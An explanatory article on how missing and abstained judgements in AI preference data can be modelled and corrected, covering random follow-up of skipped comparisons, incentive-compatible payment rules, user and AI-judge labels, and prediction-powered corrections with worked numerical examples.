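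A shared-parameter model links raters' choices to their abstentions. In Rao and Kupper's model, a simple example, the same reward gap determines both which response a rater chooses and how likely the rater is to be undecided. A skip therefore helps to estimate the size of the gap. This is an exception to the earlier result that a skipped row carries no information when skipping depends only on the prompt and responses. The skip doesn't show which response is better, because raters are equally likely to be undecided whichever one is ahead.

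Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (November 2026) work out how much such information is worth for a classifier. Sending an item to a labeller provides information equal to

rJ + r(1 − r)qqᵀ,

where r is the response probability. J is the information in a returned label, so the first term is the value of a label multiplied by the chance of getting one. The second term is the value of seeing whether the labeller answers at all. The vector q measures how much the log-odds of an answer would change if the model's parameters changed, and qqᵀ is its product with itself, a matrix like J. The factor r(1 − r) is largest when r is 50% and falls to zero when r is 0% or 100%, because an abstention that everyone expected reveals nothing.

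The second term overstates what the developer learns about the classifier. In one version of the model, the log-odds of an answer are

η₀ + η₁ × uncertainty,

where the uncertainty comes from the classifier. The numbers η₀ and η₁ describe the labeller's general willingness and how strongly uncertainty affects it. They are nuisance parameters, which the developer must estimate but doesn't otherwise care about. If many labellers abstain on an item, the item may be uncertain or the labellers may just be unwilling.

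Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan prove that only part of the second term remains, the part that comes from effects of the classifier on abstention that a change in the nuisance parameters couldn't reproduce. If there are no such effects, the abstentions add nothing to what the returned labels reveal about the classifier. If all the items have the same uncertainty, the data can't separate η₀ from η₁.

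In Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan's simulations, labellers answered 40% of the time on average and became less likely to answer as uncertainty rose. To measure what the abstention term contributed, they removed it from the rule for choosing items and changed nothing else. Including the term lowered the mean excess error in all six settings where abstention was informative, but the difference was statistically clear in only one. In that setting, it cut the excess error by 23%, or about 0.01 percentage points of classification error.

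Most of the full method's benefit came from accounting for the chance of getting no label. With 900 requests and a strong link between uncertainty and abstention, entropy sampling, which picks the items the classifier is least sure about, had an excess error of 0.063 percentage points. Only about 20% of its requests produced a label. Multiplying the value of each label by the chance of receiving it reduced the excess error to 0.018 points, and the full method reduced it to 0.017.

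The test on the complaints data used real abstentions from ten workers. Each method started with the same sample of 300 complaints, then selected 150 to 600 more.

| Method | Error after 150 more requests | Error after 600 more requests |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 26.0% | 24.7% |
| Entropy sampling | 24.6% | 23.5% |
| Label value multiplied by response probability | 25.8% | 23.2% |
| Full method | 25.8% | 23.1% |

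Plain entropy sampling was best at the smallest budget. At the largest budget, the full method beat the version that only discounted for abstention by about 0.1 percentage points. That difference was statistically significant on average, but individually for only one of the ten workers. The two methods also calculated information differently, so we can't attribute the gain to the abstention term alone.

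Even this small gain depends on two favourable assumptions: every returned label is correct, and abstention is independent of a complaint's hidden category once its text is known. For preference data, the second assumption would mean that raters who would choose A skip as often as those who would choose B. The method therefore doesn't correct for the skips that can reverse a reward gap.

Linking abstention to uncertainty would also be risky when comparisons are hard for different reasons. On the jogging tips, an abstention correctly suggests a small gap. On the proofs, most lay raters abstain although the gap is 3, and a model that attributed this to uncertainty would pull the two scores together, much as a mistaken tie does. The developer could prevent this by letting η₀ vary freely from pair to pair, which would let the model attribute the abstentions to the raters instead. But η₀ could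 then account for any number of abstentions on any pair, so abstentions would no longer provide information about the gap on the jogging tips either.

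## How can the missing judgements be collected?

The accuracy of statistical models of abstention depends on their assumptions about the answers that raters didn't give. A developer who kept a record of the skips can replace some of those assumptions with data by collecting judgements on a random sample of the skipped comparisons. A few hundred of these judgements can correct a dataset of thousands of comparisons.

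### What to record

The interface needs separate buttons for "about equal", "both bad" and "can't tell", because each answer calls for a different next step. A rater who presses "can't tell" can then pick a reason from a short list.

| Rater's answer | Sensible next step |
|---|---|
| About equal | Train on it as a tie |
| Both bad | Ask which response is less bad |
| Can't tell: outside my knowledge | Send the pair to a specialist |
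| Can't tell: would take too long to check | Allow more time, or supply evidence |
| Can't tell: unclear what the prompt or the guidelines want | Clarify the guidelines before asking anyone else |
| Can't tell: distressing content | Offer the pair only to raters who have agreed to see such material |

Raters won't always give their true reason for abstaining. For example, a tired mathematician may claim not to know the subject. Sending experts a few pairs from each category would show how far to trust the stated reasons. If only raters who abstain have to give a reason, they also have a small incentive to guess instead. Asking the other raters for a confidence rating would even out the work.

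Baig and colleagues kept an unusually full record of how researchers judged AI safety research proposals for the *TASTE* benchmark. The researchers scored each proposal in three ways, rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong, and wrote comments, then gave revised answers after a discussion. The discussions showed that some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, which a second reading is enough to fix, while others were about whether a technique would work, which more expertise might settle.

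Software should also log every time it shows a rater a comparison, including the rater's identifier and qualifications, the order of the responses, the time taken and the outcome. If three raters skip a pair and a fourth answers, the log should contain four entries. Each entry should also record how the software chose the rater, because later corrections depend on knowing which assignments were random. Raters need to know that they won't lose work for honest skips. Otherwise, logging their skip rates will encourage them to guess.

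### Following up a random sample of skips

Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz addressed a similar problem in *The Problem of Non-Response in Sample Surveys* (1946). Postal questionnaires were cheap, but many people didn't return them. Interviewers got better response rates but cost much more. Hansen and Hurwitz proposed double sampling, which meant posting questionnaires to the whole sample, then sending interviewers to a random subset of the people who hadn't replied.

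Suppose a developer collects 10,000 comparisons between a longer and a shorter answer, and raters skip 1,500 of them. Of the 8,500 labels, 70% favour the longer answer. The developer picks 300 of the skipped comparisons at random and sends them to experts, who favour the longer answer in 45%. Those 300 stand in for all 1,500, so the corrected share is

0.85 × 70% + 0.15 × 45% = 66.25%.

Even with no skips, a sample of 10,000 would have a standard error of about 0.47 percentage points. Judging only one in five of the skipped comparisons raises this to about 0.6 points. Deleting the skips would give a slightly smaller standard error, 0.5 points, but the estimate would be 3.75 points too high.

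A smaller follow-up would still be worthwhile. With 60 expert judgements, the standard error is about 1.1 points, well below the error from deletion. Doubling the follow-up from 300 to 600 judgements lowers the standard error only from 0.6 to 0.5 points, because most of the uncertainty then comes from the original sample.

Each of the 300 follow-up comparisons gets a weight of 5 in the training loss because it represents five skipped ones. Without the weights, the combined data would favour the longer answer 69.1% of the time, and most of the correction would be lost. Weighting reduces precision, so the 8,800 weighted labels give about the same precision as 6,250 equally weighted ones.

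For a reward model that used only length, the correction would reduce the gap in favour of the longer answer from 0.85 to 0.67. A more flexible model could learn from the same labels that length counts slightly against an answer on the skipped comparisons, where the experts' judgements imply a gap of −0.20. It can learn that exception only if its training data includes labels for that kind of comparison.

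### Why the sample must be random

Experts who choose which comparisons to judge would probably pick the ones that look quick or interesting. Suppose 900 of the skipped comparisons involve short answers, where experts would favour the longer one 55% of the time, and 600 involve long proofs, where they would favour it 30% of the time. The average across all 1,500 is 45%. If the experts judge 300 comparisons from the first group and none from the second, the corrected share comes out at 67.75%, and the mistake can't be detected from the data.

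The chances of selection don't have to be equal, as long as the developer knows them and none is zero. To learn more about the proofs, the developer could select 180 of the 600 proofs and 120 of the 900 short answers. Each selected proof would then get a weight of 3.3 and each selected short answer a weight of 7.5.

Experts may also skip some comparisons. If they judge 240 of the 300 and favour the longer answer in 108, the longer answer's share in the follow-up could be from 36% to 56%. Its overall share then lies between 64.9% and 67.9%, a range of 3 points, compared with 15 before the follow-up. The developer can narrow the range again by sending a random sample of the remaining 60 comparisons to people with more specialised knowledge. Replacing the 60 with comparisons that the experts find easier would bring back the original bias.

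In Hansen and Hurwitz's postal survey, interviewers got answers from the same people who had ignored the questionnaire. Here, experts answer in place of the raters who skipped, so the 66.25% combines general raters' opinions on most comparisons with experts' opinions on the rest. A developer who wants expert opinion throughout also has to send experts a random sample of the answered comparisons. That sample would catch confident errors, which a follow-up of skips misses because overconfident raters don't skip.

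### Asking the same rater for a guess

It is cheaper to follow up with the rater who abstained. The software can ask for a best guess after a random fifth of "can't tell" responses and store it separately from ordinary labels. Each guess again gets a weight of 5 in any estimate of what the original raters would have chosen.

These guesses can test whether skipping is unrelated to the answer a rater would have given, the assumption that causes the most trouble for statistical corrections. If raters who skipped a set of pairs guess A much less often than other raters chose A on the same pairs, people who lean towards B must be skipping more.

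Alternatively, the developer could remove the "can't tell" button from a random subset of comparisons. This avoids a follow-up question, which might make raters reluctant to press the button, but the results are much less precise. Suppose raters must answer 2,000 of the 10,000 comparisons and may abstain on the rest. The developer would then estimate the abstainers' preferences by dividing the difference between the two groups by the 15% abstention rate. The standard error for the share of abstainers who prefer a given response is about 8 points, compared with about 3 points for 300 guesses collected directly through a follow-up question.

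Required answers help measure skipping, but they may not belong in the training data. The developer can check by comparing some of them with expert labels. If the answers agree with the experts only half the time, the raters were right to abstain, and training on them would add noise. If they agree 80% of the time, the raters knew more than they thought, and the developer may be discouraging useful answers.

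### Paying for honest abstention

Payment per label rewards guessing, since a skip earns nothing and a guess earns the full rate. Nihar Shah and Dengyong Zhou designed an alternative in *Double or Nothing* (2015). The developer hides some questions with known answers among the others and calculates a bonus from those alone. The bonus starts at a small amount. Each right answer multiplies it by 1/T, where T is the confidence above which the developer wants people to answer. A skip leaves the bonus unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero.

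If someone is right with probability p, answering multiplies their expected bonus by p/T and skipping leaves it unchanged, so answering pays only if p is greater than T. The title comes from setting T at one half, where each right answer doubles the bonus. That setting gives no incentive to skip a choice between two responses, because even a coin flip is right half the time.

With T at 75%, three hidden comparisons and a maximum bonus of $1, the bonus starts at 42 cents and grows by a third with each right answer:

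| Result on the hidden comparisons | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Three right | $1.00 |
| Two right, one skipped | $0.75 |
| One right, two skipped | $0.56 |
| Three skipped | $0.42 |
| Any wrong | $0 |

Answering would lower the expected bonus by 20% for a rater who is 60% sure and raise it by 20% for one who is 90% sure. A rater who skips everything still earns 42 cents here, but would earn less than 6 cents with ten hidden comparisons. The rule therefore also discourages the low-effort skipping that worried Krosnick.

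Shah and Zhou prove that their payment rule is the only one that gives workers an incentive to answer honestly while paying the minimum to anyone whose attempted answers are all wrong. In experiments covering more than 900 worker-task pairs, the rule significantly reduced error rates at the same or lower cost. Some of that reduction comes simply from workers skipping questions they would have got wrong, which the rule encourages. The developer still has to find someone to judge the skipped questions.

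The rule works less well for overconfident raters. A lay rater may feel 80% sure that the fluent but faulty proof is better, and so expect choosing it to raise their bonus by 7%. If such raters are right only 30% of the time, answering actually lowers their expected bonus by 60%. They can learn from their mistakes only if the hidden comparisons include similar proofs and the platform tells them which answers were wrong. Close pairs such as the jogging tips can't serve as hidden comparisons, because neither choice is wrong.

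If a single error can lose people their whole bonus, cautious people may also skip comparisons they could have judged. Their skips would be honest but too frequent, which makes a random follow-up more important.

### Domain experts and general raters

Experts cost more, but on some comparisons no realistic number of general raters can replace them. If general raters comparing a sound proof with a faulty one choose the sound one 57% of the time, it takes about 135 independent votes for the majority to be right 95% of the time, which is as often as a single mathematician. If the raters share a bias towards the faulty proof, adding more of them doesn't help.

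Measured differences between annotators and experts are often smaller. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, found that human annotators' scores agreed with domain experts' about 70% of the time, and that a group of AI annotators agreed about 64% of the time. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often experts agree with one another. The AI figure is also more than two years old.

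Experts can agree barely more often than chance. In *TASTE*, two researchers who had independently judged the same proposals agreed on only 53% of comparisons. Discussion alone did not help. Baig and colleagues found 49% agreement with researchers outside the discussion after everyone had revised their answers. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements that researchers had revised and felt strongly confident about, which made up 18% of the total.

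Collecting those judgements took roughly 90 hours of work for the 45 prompts, because four researchers each spent about 30 minutes on every prompt, including the discussion. A developer could justify that much time per prompt for a test set or a few hundred follow-up comparisons, but hardly for an entire training set.

If a developer kept only the confident judgements from an expert follow-up, the data would leave out the comparisons that even experts found hard and would no longer represent all the skips. This filtering is reasonable in a benchmark, which needs reliable answers, but a follow-up should keep the uncertain judgements and record how confident the expert was in each one.

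### Users who judge their own questions

Users of an AI system often know more about their own questions than a hired rater would. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) starts from ChatGPT's practice of occasionally showing a user two responses and asking which is better. But users have no reason to choose carefully, and the developer can't plant test questions in their conversations.

Cai and Li's solution is to generate the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other. If a fraction p of people would prefer the stronger model's response, they assume that a user picks it with probability

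1/2 + η(p − 1/2),

where η is the user's attentiveness. A user with η at 1 chooses as the general population would, and one with η at 0 flips a coin.

Suppose half of all users are fully attentive and pick the stronger model 70% of the time, while the other half click at random. A user who picks the stronger model 14 times out of 20 then has an 84% probability of being attentive. For a user who picks it 10 times, the probability is 15%. The developer can train only on labels from users who are probably attentive. Cai and Li report that this filtering improved the models they trained.

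The filter could remove some of the most valuable users. It assumes that the stronger model wins equally often for everybody, but a mathematician may ask questions on which the two models do equally well. Even a careful mathematician would then pick each model about half the time and look like someone clicking at random. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when this assumption fails. Even so, attentiveness can't be distinguished from the difference between the models using the choices alone. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive (η = 1) with p at 60%, or barely attentive (η = 0.2) with p at 100%.

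Attentive users may also lack the knowledge to judge a response. They are probably the best judges of whether it met their needs, but they are less reliable on whether an unfamiliar proof is sound, so the comparison screen should let them abstain from that judgement too.

### Raters with AI help

An AI critique can help raters judge a comparison that they lack the expertise to judge alone. For the faulty proof about uniform continuity, the critique could give the example of the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which are all positive but have no smallest member. A lay rater can check that easily, but would still have to trust the critique's claim that the proof relies on such a set having a smallest member.

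In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues found that AI critics caught more bugs in computer code than paid human reviewers but also invented some. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. This suggests that human checking still helps, although both the critics and the code came from models that are now old.

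Jain and colleagues asked participants to check the accuracy of single sentences with help from an AI assistant. Participants relied too heavily on the assistant when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. For skipped comparisons, it is therefore safer to show annotators a quotation from a source or point them to the doubtful line than to recommend A, because a "human" label given after a recommendation may largely repeat the AI's opinion.

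Developers can measure the effect of a critic's help by showing it on a random half of the follow-up comparisons and having experts judge a sample from both halves. Fewer skips alone wouldn't show that the help works, since a persuasive but mistaken critic would also lead annotators to answer more often.

### AI judges

An AI judge never has to skip a comparison, and it costs far less than an expert. Leading models would immediately find the flaw in the uniform continuity proof, so their label for that comparison would be much better than a lay rater's. An AI judge's labels are doubtful where experts rely on judgement that nobody can check against an answer.

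*TASTE* tests that kind of judgement. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' labels 60% of the time at maximum reasoning effort and 48% at low effort, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With 92 pairs, the margin of error for each model is about 10 percentage points. No other model that Baig and colleagues tested did clearly better than guessing.

The human figure is approximate. Baig and colleagues estimated it by drawing one score for each proposal from researchers outside the original discussion and leaving out ties. The figure is 83% if only pairs where the same outside researcher scored both proposals are used, but that covers just 50 of the 92 pairs.

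Fable 5 did much worse when both proposals answered the same prompt. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, which implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Much of the problem came from models favouring the proposal that answered the prompt more directly, which the researchers had been instructed not to focus on. This may be less of a problem in ordinary preference data, even though its comparisons nearly always share a prompt, because raters there usually want the prompt answered.

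Swapping the order of the proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. A developer can average over both orders, as Baig and colleagues did, but the models most affected by order still tended to score worse. Showing the models examples of the experts' preferences helped some models but not others. The models often learned which techniques a particular researcher liked rather than what made a proposal good.

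Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on *TASTE*, although Baig and colleagues place them among the best models on general benchmarks for AI agents. Good results on other benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a model can judge skipped comparisons, and a developer who wants to use its labels has to test it on those comparisons.

### Correcting many cheap labels with a few trusted ones

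The same expert labels that test a judge can also correct it. Suppose an AI judge labels 9,500 comparisons and favours the longer answer in 62% of them. Experts judge another 500, drawn at random from the same pool, and favour the longer answer in 54%. On those 500, the judge favours it in 61%. The corrected share is

54% + λ × (62% − 61%),

where λ sets how much to rely on the judge. The judge's bias towards length affects both the 62% and the 61%, so it cancels. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

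The expert labels alone would give 54% with a standard error of 2.2 points. How much the judge improves on that depends on how often it agrees with the experts.

| Agreement between judge and experts | Standard error with λ = 1 | Standard error with the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.8 points | 1.6 points (λ about 0.7) |
| 60% | 2.9 points | 2.2 points (λ about 0.2) |

At 85% agreement, the judge's labels make 500 expert judgements as informative as about 940. At 60%, the level Fable 5 reached on *TASTE*, they add almost nothing, and giving them full weight makes the estimate worse than ignoring them. The correction removes the judge's bias but can't add information that is missing from its labels.

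A reward model can use the same formula, with average losses in place of the percentages. The training loss is the average loss on the expert labels, plus λ times the average loss on the judge's 9,500 labels, minus λ times the average loss on the judge's labels for the 500 expert comparisons.

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, point out that this method stays imprecise when trusted labels are very scarce, however many cheap ones there are. They accept some of the judge's bias in exchange for a steadier estimate. The best share of the bias to correct is

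a = B² / (B² + S/n),

where B is the judge's bias, n is the number of trusted labels, and S is the variance in the trusted labels that the judge's labels can't explain. In the example with 85% agreement, B is 7 points and S is about 0.126. With 500 expert labels, a is 0.95, so almost the whole correction is worth making. With 20, it falls to 0.44.

But the developer has to estimate B from the same few labels. With 20 labels, the standard error of that estimate would be about 8.5 points, which is larger than the bias. Frankel and colleagues adjust the correction continuously during training and report better results than earlier methods on several tasks. Their largest preference experiment used UltraFeedback, where language models supplied the labels.

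All these corrections assume that the trusted labels come from a random sample of all comparisons, not just the ones raters answered. Suppose the judge overstates the preference for longer answers by 7 points on the comparisons that raters answered and by 25 points on the 15% they skipped. Experts who checked only answered comparisons would measure a bias of 7 points, and subtracting that from the judge's overall estimate would leave it 2.7 points too high. The trusted sample must therefore include skipped comparisons, with weights if the developer selected them at a different rate.

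A single average correction can also hide large differences between comparisons. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, estimate a separate error rate for every item, by matching noisy labels with a few clean labels on similar items. They work with ratings of single responses as good or bad. If 20% of good responses get a bad rating and 30% of bad responses get a good one, a response that half of raters call good has a true share of

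(0.5 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.2 − 0.3) = 40%.

The method requires the two error rates to add up to less than 1. It would fail on comparisons of the proofs, where the rates would add up to 1.4 because 70% of lay raters choose the wrong proof whichever side of the screen it appears on. It could also go wrong if the language model that does the matching treats sound and faulty proofs as similar, since clean labels on one kind would then affect the other.

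The remaining decision is how to divide the budget. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) treat this as a problem of designing the missing data. Each item has a known chance of getting an expensive true label, a cheap comparison of two AI-generated answers, or nothing. Their method uses what the developer already knows about each item to set these chances so that the final estimate is as precise as possible within the budget. Because the software makes each assignment at random with these probabilities, the missing judgements are missing at random by design.

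They find that some true labels are always necessary, because without them the estimate never settles on the right value. Cheap comparisons are worth buying only if they provide enough information for their price. But the formula assumes that a comparison always identifies the answer closer to the truth, and they generated the comparisons in their test, on the politeness of online requests, under the same assumption. The assumption fails for lay raters who prefer the faulty proof, so a developer following the formula would buy too many judgements from lay raters and too few from mathematicians.
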